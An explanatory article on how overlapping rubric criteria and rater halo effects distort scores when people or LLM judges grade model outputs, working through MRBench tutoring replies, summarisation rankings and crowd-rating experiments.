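# Overlapping rubric criteria in grading LLM responses: what happens when dimensions are treated as independent

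## What does it mean to treat grading criteria as independent?

A rubric lists the criteria for judging a piece of work, defines each one, and sets out the levels or labels a grader may give. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. Developers of large language models (LLMs) now use them to grade what the models write, because a summary or a tutor's reply seldom has an answer key. The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that receives the rubric and the response in its prompt and returns a score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, name two uses for LLM judges' scores, as benchmarks that compare models and as rewards that steer a model during training.

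Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion, and atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes-or-no propositions. SummEval, a widely used collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, uses an analytic rubric. Human raters gave every summary four scores from 1 to 5, for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*).

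The main reason to want four scores is to diagnose what went wrong. An overall 3 out of 5 could belong to a clumsy but accurate summary or to a smooth one that gets the facts wrong, and the two need different fixes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, add that separate scores let developers see which criteria graders apply unreliably and improve a system on the particular criteria it fails. The other reason is training, though the case for separate scores is less clear there. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an LLM judge check each criterion and used the weighted total as the reward for a model in training. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which did best overall.

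Scoring criteria separately is worth the effort only if each score adds information that the others don't. Rubric designers therefore ask for criteria that are "independent" or "orthogonal", but they use these words to make at least four different claims.

### Four claims behind one word

One claim, which we can call distinct definitions, is that the criteria are worded so that no two test the same thing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes instructions for rubric writers, with an example of a bad criterion that requires a response both to identify George Washington as the first US president and to mention his two terms. The writer should split this criterion because it bundles two facts. *RubricArmor* (2026) includes a similar check that criteria be "non-overlapping". The rubric-generation prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*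 (2026) has a slightly stricter instruction, that each criterion test "a distinct quality dimension or independent failure mode". A rubric writer can inspect the wording for duplicates, but whether two failures occur together depends on responses that may not exist yet.

Treating criteria as independent can mean assuming that the qualities they measure are uncorrelated, so that, across the responses under study, those that do well on one criterion tend to do neither better nor worse on another. Criteria can have distinct definitions and still be correlated. For example, one criterion may ask whether a response names Washington and another whether it mentions his two terms. These are different facts, but a response that mentions the two terms will nearly always have named him as well. Uncorrelated criteria are "orthogonal" in the strict sense. Subtracting the mean from each criterion's scores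 gives two vectors that are perpendicular exactly when the correlation is zero.

Independent judgement means that the grader's verdict on a criterion depends only on the response and that criterion, not on the other criteria or their scores. The usual way to encourage it is separate scoring, with one criterion per sitting or model call, rather than joint scoring, with all the criteria at once. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default. A judge in a separate call cannot copy its verdict from another criterion, but it still reads the whole response and may be swayed by whatever stands out in it.

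Scores can be correlated even when each criterion is judged independently. If the accurate summaries in a collection also tend to be fluent, a perfect grader who judges accuracy and fluency separately will correctly give correlated scores.

The last claim, separate evidence, concerns what happens to the scores afterwards. It says that one may add them up, each counting as a further piece of information about quality. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward for a response as

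reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight of that criterion. With five criteria of equal weight, a mistake that breaks one of them lowers the reward from 1 to 0.8. If the same mistake breaks two, the reward drops to 0.6. This is why *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) has a rule that each factual claim appear in exactly one criterion: redundancy "inflates the penalty for a single error". The rule takes care of duplicated wording. It does nothing about one underlying fault that breaks two differently worded criteria.

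### One tutoring reply

When criteria are treated as independent, a reply can fail one and pass another. MRBench is a benchmark of tutors' replies to students who have made a mistake in mathematics. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) told annotators to treat its criteria as independent and orthogonal. One reply in the benchmark, "24 × 10 = ?", fails on providing guidance, which requires correct and relevant help such as a hint or an explanation. It passes on actionability, which measures whether the student can tell what to do next, because it is clear that the student should multiply 24 by 10.

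The definitions of guidance and actionability are distinct, since a reply such as "24 × 10 = ?" can meet one and miss the other. Maurya and colleagues take this example as further proof that the criteria need to be treated as independent. It is good evidence that the definitions differ, but it doesn't show how often guidance and actionability occur together. In a set of ten replies, for example, five might offer guidance and a clear next step, four might offer neither, and the tenth might be "24 × 10 = ?". The definitions would still be distinct, but the correlation between the two criteria would be 0.82. Adding the two scores would then count nearly the same thing twice in nine of the ten replies.

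Independent judgement can fail on this reply too. An annotator who has just marked it down for guidance may decide the whole reply is poor and mark it down for actionability as well. The second mark then comes from that overall impression rather than from a separate judgement of actionability. If the annotator had judged the two criteria separately, the correlation over the ten replies would still have been 0.82.

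### Correlation and kappa

Studies of overlapping criteria rely mostly on two statistics, and they answer different questions.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The most common measure, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1. For each response, the amounts by which its two scores fall above or below their averages are multiplied together. Pearson's r is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations. An r of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no straight-line trend. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other explains, so an r of 0.47 corresponds to about 22%.

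Correlation does not measure how high or low the scores are overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human marks were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), distinguishes correlation, which measures whether a judge preserves the relative ordering of the experts' scores, from agreement, which measures whether it assigns the same labels.

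Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement. It applies to two graders who label the same responses on the same criterion, and it discounts the agreement that they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same overall share of each label but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two graders check 100 replies for whether the tutor gives away the answer. Each says yes to 10 replies, but only 4 of those are the same. They agree on 88 replies (4 yes, 84 no), but chance alone would produce agreement on 82, because nearly every label is a no. Kappa is therefore 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cautions that, for real judges, raw agreement can substantially overstate consistency when one label dominates.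 For ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement of one level as milder than a disagreement of four.

Two graders who both raise every score because a response sounds confident will agree closely, so a high kappa does not show that two criteria are distinct, or even that the graders judged them independently. The correlation between two criteria over many responses is the statistic to start from when checking for overlap, but it is difficult to interpret.

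### True overlap and halo

Two criteria can correlate for two reasons. True overlap is dependence in the responses themselves, which a perfect grader would also find. Halo is extra similarity that the grader adds, because a general impression or one prominent criterion influences the scores on other criteria. Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, in ratings of people, and most of the theory comes from psychologists who study such ratings. Their terms can mislead, because many of them, including Eckes and Jin (2022) in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call true overlap "true halo" and call halo "illusory halo".

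For decades researchers used the correlations between criteria as a direct measure of halo. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, found this in their survey of the research, along with three other indices, such as how little a rater's scores for one person vary from criterion to criterion. All of these indices mix true overlap with halo. A simple model of a score makes the problem exact:

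observed score = true quality on the criterion + the grader's general impression + error.

The impression is the same for every criterion of a given response but varies from response to response. Error is random and differs for every score. Assume that the impression has nothing to do with the true qualities, that the errors have nothing to do with anything, and that each true quality has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Write ρ for the true correlation between two criteria, g for the variance of the impression and e for the variance of the error. The two observed scores share ρ through the responses and g through the grader, so their covariance, the part of their variation that they have in common, is ρ + g. Each observed score has a variance of 1 + g + e. The observed correlation is the ratio of the two:

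r = (ρ + g) / (1 + g + e).

In one case, the criteria overlap little and the grader has a strong general impression. In another, the criteria overlap heavily and the grader is careless but has no general impression.

| | Weak overlap, strong halo | Strong overlap, no halo |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation (ρ) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Impression variance (g) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error variance (e) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Covariance (ρ + g) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
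| Variance of each score (1 + g + e) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Observed correlation | 0.8/1.7 = 0.47 | 0.8/1.7 = 0.47 |

The two cases have identical variances, covariances and correlations, so nobody could tell from a correlation table alone which one produced it. But they call for opposite responses. If halo is strong, the criteria are worth keeping and the grading needs to be fixed; without the general impression, the observed correlation would fall to 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. If true overlap is strong, better grading would raise the correlation towards 0.8.

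Scoring everything many times and averaging also can't show whether a correlation comes from halo or from the criteria themselves. Averaging removes random error, but not an impression the grader forms every time. In the case with strong halo, the correlation would settle at 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. An errorless grader with no halo would find the same correlation for criteria whose true correlation is 0.53.

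Error can even hide halo, by lowering the observed correlation. With a true correlation of 0.8, an impression variance of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.8, the observed correlation is 1.0/2.0, or 0.5, which is well below the true figure even though halo is present. Several rating studies have found observed correlations lower than the true ones, a result psychologists named "negative halo error". Reanalyses of two data sets in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* supported much the same explanation, that ordinary positive halo was combined with inaccurate rating.

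The model is a simplification of older ones. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have split ratings into more parts. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* lists these as the effects of the particular criterion, general performance, the individual rater and the rater's role, plus error. The general performance effect can be real, because some responses are better all round and so have higher true scores on every criterion. A grader's favourable impression also raises all the observed scores together, and the two effects look the same in the arithmetic.

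The model treats the general impression as a separate quantity that adds equally to every criterion. Solomonson and Lance (1997) tested this on performance ratings in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*. They found that the general impression affected all criteria about equally, however much the criteria truly overlapped, and that it operated independently of what raters recalled of actual behaviour. Both findings fit the model well. In an experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in true correlation, but only extreme differences between the sets reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. This makes it hard to infer overlap from a table of scores. The model allows for this result if the impression and error are large, since a change in ρ is then divided by a large number.

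*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because they could not separate true halo from illusory halo. Eckes and Jin consider that too pessimistic today, since statistical models can sometimes separate the two, provided that the criteria differ in difficulty. A rater who gives a person much the same score on easy and hard criteria is probably following an overall impression. Raw correlations still call for caution. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found average correlations between sub-scores of 0.48 to 0.79 for the LLM judges and 0.64 for the human marks, but did not treat these alone as evidence of halo, because students who are good at one part of writing tend to be good at the others.

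One way to look for halo without a model is to compare two groups of graders on the same responses. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary in SummEval. Haldar and colleagues note that the experts separated the four criteria, while the crowd rated them almost interchangeably. Both groups rated the same summaries, so the true overlap was the same and the difference must come from the graders. Random carelessness in the crowd cannot explain it, because random error lowers correlations. Halo is the likelier cause, though Eckes and Jin point out that experts may also be subject to some halo, so their scores are not a pure measure of true overlap.

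## Why do criteria overlap, and what does the tutoring example show?

Some overlap is present in the responses before anyone grades them. Maurya and colleagues expected the criteria in MRBench, the benchmark that contains the reply "24 × 10 = ?", to overlap, even though they told annotators to treat them as independent. They write that a reply that reveals the answer is less likely to be actionable, and they leave the study of relationships between the criteria to future work.

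### The design of MRBench

Earlier researchers had judged AI tutors on different lists of qualities, which made the tutors hard to compare. Maurya and colleagues merged four of these lists into a rubric with eight criteria. Five of them concern the student's mistake:

- mistake identification: whether the tutor recognises that there is a mistake
- mistake location: whether the reply points accurately to a genuine mistake and where it is
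- revealing of the answer: whether the tutor gives away the final answer, right or wrong
- providing guidance: whether the reply offers correct and relevant help
- actionability: whether the student can tell what to do next

The other three are tone, human-likeness and coherence with what the student has said. Every criterion has three labels. For most these are "yes", "to some extent" and "no", but tone can be encouraging, neutral or offensive, and revealing a correct answer has a different label from revealing an incorrect one.

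The benchmark has 192 dialogues, each of which ends after a student has made a mistake or shown confusion. Sixty come from Bridge, a collection of short exchanges between human tutors and elementary-school students. The other 132 come from MathDial, where human tutors work through middle-school problems with an LLM that plays the student. Seven LLMs each wrote the tutor's next reply in every dialogue. Expert human tutors wrote another 192 replies, and novices, who appear only in Bridge, wrote 60, for a total of 1,596.

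Four annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science labelled the replies. In a pilot, all four labelled the same eight dialogues and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.65. In the main round, two annotators independently labelled 40 of the 192 dialogues, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which is substantial agreement by the usual convention. But the same annotator labelled a reply on all eight criteria, so some of the overlap in the labels could be due to a halo effect.

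To compare tutors, Maurya and colleagues use the share of a tutor's replies that received the desired label. The desired label is "no" for revealing the answer, "encouraging" for tone and "yes" for everything else. "To some extent" therefore counts as a miss, just as "no" does. These are the shares, in per cent, for the five criteria about the mistake:

| Tutor | Identifies mistake | Locates mistake | Withholds answer | Gives guidance | Actionable |
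|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (60 replies) | 43.33 | 16.67 | 80.00 | 11.67 | 1.67 |
| Expert | 76.04 | 63.02 | 90.62 | 67.19 | 76.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.21 | 54.69 | 73.96 | 45.31 | 42.71 |
| Phi3 | 28.65 | 26.04 | 73.96 | 17.71 | 11.98 |
| Gemini | 63.02 | 39.58 | 67.71 | 37.50 | 42.71 |
| Sonnet | 85.42 | 69.79 | 94.79 | 59.38 | 60.94 |
| Mistral | 93.23 | 73.44 | 86.46 | 63.54 | 70.31 |
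| GPT-4 | 94.27 | 84.38 | 53.12 | 76.04 | 46.35 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94.27 | 84.38 | 80.73 | 77.08 | 74.48 |

### Does revealing the answer make a reply less actionable?

If the tutor has already given the final answer, the student may have nothing left to do. Maurya and colleagues use this to explain GPT-4's low score for actionability, and a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B supports their explanation. The two models identify and locate mistakes equally often and give guidance almost equally often. But GPT-4 withholds the answer in 53.12% of its replies, compared with 80.73% for Llama-3.1-405B, and 46.35% of its replies are actionable, compared with 74.48%.

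But withholding the answer does not make a reply actionable. Novice tutors withheld it in 80.00% of their replies, about as often as Llama-3.1-405B, but only 1.67% of those replies (one in 60) were actionable. Many were short remarks such as "this is a good try", which don't reveal the answer because they say nothing about the problem. Phi3 and Llama-3.1-8B withheld the answer exactly equally often, but Llama-3.1-8B's replies were actionable more than three times as often.

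Maurya and colleagues do not report correlations between criteria, but their percentages are enough to calculate some. Across the nine tutors, the correlation between withholding the answer and actionability is 0.37. It is sensitive to which tutors are included, falling to 0.26 without the experts and rising to 0.54 without the novices.

Splitting the results by dataset weakens the claim further. All eight tutors that appear in both datasets withheld the answer more often on MathDial than on Bridge. If withholding the answer made replies more actionable, actionability scores should have risen too, but they fell for five of the eight. GPT-4, for example, withheld the answer in 25.66% of replies on Bridge and 65.60% on MathDial, while its actionability fell from 63.53% to 38.54%. At least about 38% of its Bridge replies (63.53% minus 25.66%) therefore both revealed the answer and were actionable,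 which is at least about half of the replies that revealed it.

These split figures need care because the paper's appendix swaps the column headings for coherence and actionability. The weighted averages match the main results only when the headings are switched back. Some of the percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of replies. MathDial has longer dialogues and harder problems, which could make replies less actionable whether or not they reveal the answer.

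In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label an AI tutor's feedback on 10,235 code submissions from a programming course, applying all eight criteria. They compared two versions of the tutor, used in different semesters. The newer version, which targeted students' misconceptions, withheld the answer in 99.65% of its messages, compared with 93.95% for the older one. Its actionability was slightly lower, at 87.99% compared with 89.15%. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.278), though Niousha and colleagues suggest that making feedback more cautious makes it less immediately actionable.

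Niousha and colleagues also checked what students did next, which is more direct evidence of whether a revealed answer leaves students with something to do. When the older tutor's messages revealed the answer, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they acted on, compared with 50.9% when the messages did not. For the newer tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. The researchers think the students were copying. In a course where the next step is to edit a program, a revealed answer can be very easy to act on, even if the student learns little from it.

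So the overlap between revealing the answer and actionability depends on the task. The two overlap when a reply solves the problem and stops, but a tutor can also reveal the answer and set a further step, or withhold the answer and say nothing useful.

### From tutors to single replies

The correlations over the nine tutors are system-level, meaning that they compare the tutors' average scores. Response-level correlations compare the scores of single replies. The two can differ greatly, because averaging scores over 192 replies removes most of what is specific to each reply and leaves the tutor's general ability.

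Scores for identifying and locating the mistake have a correlation of 0.94 across systems, but at most 0.70 across individual replies, counting "to some extent" as a miss. About 76% of the 1,596 replies identified the mistake and 60% located it, and with those rates the correlation would reach 0.70 only if every reply that located the mistake also identified it. Despite the high system-level correlation, having both scores could help a tutor's developer find the replies, at least one in seven, that identified the mistake without fully locating it.

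The table's totals also show the minimum number of replies in which other criteria diverged. GPT-4 gave guidance in 146 replies and was actionable in 89, so at least 57 of its replies gave full guidance without a fully clear next step. The experts showed the opposite pattern, with 129 replies that gave guidance and 146 that were actionable. At least 17 of their replies were therefore like "24 × 10 = ?" in being actionable without earning a "yes" for guidance. Maurya and colleagues attribute this gap to the rule that only factually correct guidance earns a "yes", since wrong or incomplete help can still prompt the student to do something.

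The criteria still overlap considerably at the response level, as scores from a later paper show. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) turned the eight labels of each MRBench reply into a weighted sum with a maximum of 4.55. A neutral tone lowers the score by 0.025 points, and the next smallest deduction is 0.125. The 75th percentile of the scores was 4.53, so at least a quarter of the replies received the desired label on all seven criteria other than tone.

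If the seven criteria were independent, far fewer replies would have the desired label on all of them. Maurya and colleagues' figures imply that the share of replies with the desired label ranges from 51% for actionability to 82% for human-likeness, and multiplying the seven shares gives about 6%. The actual share is 25%, because good labels cluster in the same replies. Petukhova and Kochmar count 1,655 replies rather than 1,596, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap.

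### Where the overlap comes from

At least five things can make criteria overlap, and they have different consequences for the rubric.

One criterion may presuppose another. A tutor normally has to recognise that there is a mistake (identification) before pointing to it (location). But a tutor can identify a mistake without locating it, which is why all nine tutors identified mistakes more often than they located them. Annotators do not always follow this logic. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) gives the labels for eight replies to a student who has misread a problem about sharing desserts at a picnic. Mistral's reply received "yes" for identification and "no" for location, as the logic allows, but the expert's reply received "yes" for location and only "to some extent" for identification.

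Definitions can also share content, so two criteria test the same quality. Maurya and colleagues begin their description of good guidance by saying that it comes in addition to not revealing the answer immediately. An annotator who took that as part of the definition would mark a reply down on two criteria for giving the answer away. The annotators mostly seem not to have done this, since at least 44 of the 90 replies in which GPT-4 revealed the answer still received full marks for guidance. Rewording a definition can remove this kind of overlap, but not the overlap between noticing a mistake and locating it, since locating a mistake requires noticing it.

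Criteria overlap because a single defect can affect several qualities at once. In the picnic dialogue, the student correctly works out that each person gets 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but objects that these amounts are not equal, having misread the problem as requiring the same number of each dessert. Llama-3.1-8B's reply began "That's correct" and agreed that the amounts would not be equal, without correcting the misreading. It received "no" on identification, location, guidance and actionability, as did three other replies. The four definitions are distinct, but a tutor who overlooks the confusion is unlikely to locate it, help with it or suggest a sensible next step. Adding up the four scores therefore penalizes the same oversight four times.

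With other criteria, doing well on one makes it harder to do well on another. Petukhova and Kochmar give an example in which a student answers 99 when asked for 6 times 9 + 2. One reply, which reminds the student to multiply before adding and spells out the two steps, received the desired label on all eight criteria. The other reply, "Great try! What was your first step?", received full marks for guidance and actionability, but only "to some extent" for identification and "no" for location. Human annotators still preferred the second reply because it led the student towards the mistake instead of explaining it. A tutor who wants the student to find the mistake has a reason not to say where it is. Petukhova and Kochmar call this a "structural tension" between the criteria.

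A trade-off between two criteria can offset their overlap and bring the correlation close to zero. Across the nine tutors, withholding the answer and giving guidance have a correlation of only 0.05. Without GPT-4, it rises to 0.54, because the better tutors among the other eight tend to do both well. GPT-4 reveals the answer more often than any other tutor but ranks second for guidance, because the replies that reveal the answer often include a useful explanation, according to Maurya and colleagues.

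The last source of overlap is the choice of responses. If a sample mixes strong and weak models, the strong ones will do better on most criteria, so the criteria will correlate even if they are unrelated within any one model's responses. This explains part of the clustering in MRBench. If the seven criteria were independent within each tutor's replies, but each tutor kept its own share of desired labels on every criterion, about 12% of replies would have the desired label on all seven. That is twice the 6% expected when differences between tutors are ignored, but Petukhova and Kochmar's scores imply at least 25%. The rest must come from dependence between criteria within each tutor's replies. Easy dialogues, shared defects and halo could all contribute, and these figures don't show how much each does.

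### A sample with one clear winner

The choice of responses can account for very high correlations between criteria. For example, *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (Nazar and Treude, 2026) compared three ways of summarising 150 Java files. One filled in sentence templates, another inferred a program's purpose from the words in its names, and the third used the LLM Mixtral. An LLM judge, Llama 3, compared the summaries with a human-written one and ranked them from first to third, with no ties allowed, on accuracy, conciseness, adequacy, code context and how well they captured the program's design pattern.

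Nazar and Treude then correlated the rankings on each criterion with the aggregate ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks.

| Criterion | Correlation with aggregate ranking | Mixtral ranked first | Mixtral ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.92 | 144 of 150 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 145 of 149 | 4 |
| Code context | 0.90 | 143 of 149 | 5 |
| Design pattern | 0.88 | 133 of 147 | 13 |
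| Conciseness | 0.40 | 67 of 149 | 72 |

Nazar and Treude conclude that conciseness captures a more distinct aspect of quality than the other four criteria. This is plausible because a summary that covers more usually needs more words, and Mixtral's summaries were either the most or the least concise in all but ten cases. There are two reasons to doubt that the other four are nearly interchangeable, even though the figures of 0.88 to 0.92 look like strong evidence that they are.

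Each criterion is part of the aggregate, so it will correlate with the aggregate even if it is unrelated to the other criteria. If five unrelated criteria vary equally and have equal weight, each will have a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with their sum. A correlation of 0.40 between conciseness and the aggregate is therefore not evidence that conciseness overlaps with the other criteria.

The other reason is that Mixtral won almost every time. Suppose that it always came first on the four criteria about content, that a separate coin toss for each criterion decided the order of the other two summaries, and that conciseness was unrelated to the rest. Each of the four would still have a correlation of about 0.87 with the sum of the five rankings. Most of the reported correlation could therefore arise because one method was much better than the other two, even if the four criteria's rankings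 of those two were unrelated. Testing whether accuracy and adequacy are distinct would require summaries of more similar quality, such as several from the same model. A halo effect is also possible here, because a single LLM judge produced all the rankings.

### How later work used the tutoring criteria

The most influential reuse of the tutoring criteria cut them from eight to four. In 2025, Kochmar and colleagues organised the BEA shared task, a competition in which more than 50 teams built systems to predict the human labels for mistake identification, mistake location, providing guidance and actionability. They enlarged the data to 300 dialogues with 2,476 replies for development and 191 dialogues with 1,547 replies for testing. On a subset of 83 replies, agreement among the six organisers was 0.64 (Fleiss' kappa).

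Kochmar and colleagues left out human-likeness because current LLMs nearly always sound human. They also dropped revealing the answer as a separate criterion, though their description of good guidance still includes not doing so immediately. A shorter rubric takes less work to apply, but this selection did little to reduce overlap. Over the nine tutors in the original table, the correlations among the four criteria they kept range from 0.84 to 0.98. Withholding the answer, which they dropped, overlapped much less with those four, with correlations of 0.37 with actionability and 0.02 to 0.06 with the other three.

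Each of the four criteria had its own track in the competition, but some entrants treated the overlap as useful information. Gombert, Zehner and Drachsler (2025) trained a model for each criterion, then merged the models to use information across all four labels. Their entry had an average ranking in the top ten. Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *AITutor-EvalKit*, trained one model on all four criteria because they considered them "closely related classification problems". It achieved an average macro-F1 of 0.60, against 0.58 for GPT-5. (Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common labels equal weight.) This is a good result for a model with only 2 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that the overlap helped, because the model differs from GPT-5 in many ways besides being trained on all four criteria together.

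In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to predict the criteria either separately or all at once. Their best separate model reached a macro-F1 of 0.75 on mistake identification before they added any artificial data, while the best joint model reached 0.60. So the overlap did not make joint prediction better than separate prediction in that case, even though a model that predicts all four labels could learn how they relate.

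Bhalerao and colleagues also encountered a limit to the overlap when they generated more training examples. They asked an LLM to write tutor replies with chosen labels and then had the same LLM check them. They obtained 1,000 replies for each criterion on its own but only 631 for all four together, because the replies rarely met all four "to some extent" at the same time. The LLM's checks may be unreliable, but a reply that partly meets one criterion can easily succeed or fail completely on another, as the question about the student's first step did.

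Petukhova and Kochmar, who worked on the original rubric, later merged some of its criteria. Four annotators compared pairs of replies and discussed what made one better than the other. The resulting list combines mistake identification with location, and actionability with scaffolding, which means leading the student to the solution step by step. Not revealing the final answer remains a separate criterion. Petukhova and Kochmar also added targetedness, which asks whether a reply addresses the student's core misunderstanding. They found that the existing labels for guidance and actionability did not distinguish scaffolding from a more detailed explanation, a difference that mattered to the people choosing between replies.

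## Do people mix criteria when they rate them together?

Psychologists have suspected for more than a century that people who rate several qualities of the same thing mix them up. *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect* (Kim, 2020) describes one of the first reports, from 1907, in which Wells noticed that judges rating American authors interpreted distinct literary traits in terms of general merit.

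Thorndike's 1920 paper made the problem famous. According to a reference article from EBSCO, he asked officers to rate trainees on one trait at a time while disregarding the others, but the scores still rose and fell together. Bingham and Freyd (1926) give some of his figures in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, ratings of intelligence correlated 0.58 with those of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the cadets, ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with those of flying ability.

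Thorndike objected to how even the correlations were, as well as how large. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, quote his remark that the estimates were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". A general impression would have this effect because it adds the same amount to every pair of scores. But Thorndike had no measure of the true correlations. The correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique is hard to believe, but the 0.58 between intelligence and leadership could be largely real.

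### Is halo an error?

For most of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that halo was common, that raters caused it, that it inflated correlations and that it did harm. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* called all the major parts of this view wrong or problematic. In *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, Balzer and Sulsky (1992) pointed out that researchers had not agreed on a definition of halo.

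Halo isn't clearly harmful. Kim describes a 1989 meta-analysis in which halo was only weakly related to the accuracy of ratings. If a rater's general impression is fairly accurate, halo may help rank people from best to worst, although it hides their particular strengths and weaknesses. Some of the correlation between ratings on different criteria is also real, because people who do one part of a job well tend to do the other parts well. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies and found that a general factor remained after controlling for halo and three other sources of error.

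None of this shows that halo is absent. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give a reason besides true overlap why correlations alone can't show whether halo is present. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student may like witty men and admire a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater's scores for likability and looks will correlate, even though neither score influenced the other.

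Nisbett and Wilson showed each of 118 students one of two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. On an 8-point scale, students liked him more in the warm version (5.48 against 3.18). They also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more appealing, and all three differences were highly significant. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so his looks had not changed. Without sound, these students could not judge whether his accent had changed.

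Most students who were asked said that liking the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Telling raters to judge each quality separately may do little if they believe they already do. The experiment is good evidence that an impression can alter a specific judgement, but the students rated a person's charm rather than the quality of a text.

### One criterion at a time or five together

In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) compared scoring criteria separately with scoring them together. They collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 usable personal profiles for a job application from workers hired on Lancers, a crowdsourcing marketplace. Other workers rated these texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition they rated a single criterion per task, and in the other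 they rated all five, in shuffled order.

For the reviews, 549 workers gave 100 ratings per text and criterion in the separate condition (25,000 in total) and 74 in the joint condition (18,500 in total). For the profiles, 589 workers gave 100 ratings per text and criterion in each condition (18,000 per condition).

| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, joint | Profiles, separate | Profiles, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
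| Mean score | 3.643 | 3.638 | 3.428 | 3.452 |
| Standard deviation of a worker's average for a text | 0.850 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.957 |
| Variance across criteria, same worker and text | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Variance across texts, same worker and criterion | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |

Joint scoring hardly changed the mean score, but it made a worker's five scores for a text more alike. The variance across criteria fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave t = 18.9 and t = 12.8 (both p < 0.001). The Brunner–Munzel test, which does not assume a normal distribution, gave the same result. The average score a worker gave a text also varied more (F = 17.5 and 14.6, both p < 0.001). These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat thousands of worker–text pairs as independent even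 though the same workers rated many texts.

Workers who scored jointly also used the extreme scores of 1 and 5 less often, and their scores varied less from text to text (t = 6.5 for reviews and 2.9 for profiles). This caution doesn't explain the whole result, because a narrower range would bring both the five scores and the averages closer together, and the averages moved apart.

The table allows a rough estimate of the correlation between criteria. If V is the variance of the workers' averages and W is the variance across criteria, the average covariance between two of the five criteria is V − W/5. The average correlation is this covariance divided by the covariance plus W. It comes to 0.53 for separate and 0.69 for joint scoring of reviews, and to 0.56 and 0.67 for profiles. (This assumes that each worker in the comparison rated a text on all five criteria. Some rated fewer in the separate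 condition, which would make its true correlations lower.)

The covariance itself rose from 0.61 to 0.75 for reviews and from 0.70 to 0.84 for profiles. A reduction in random error would have raised the correlation but left the covariance unchanged, so some shared influence on the five scores must have grown. The obvious candidate is a general impression of the text, but the worker's mood is another. Ito and Kashima released the separate tasks on different days, so a worker who was stricter on some days would have given more varied scores for that reason alone. In a joint task, a strict mood lowers all five scores at once.

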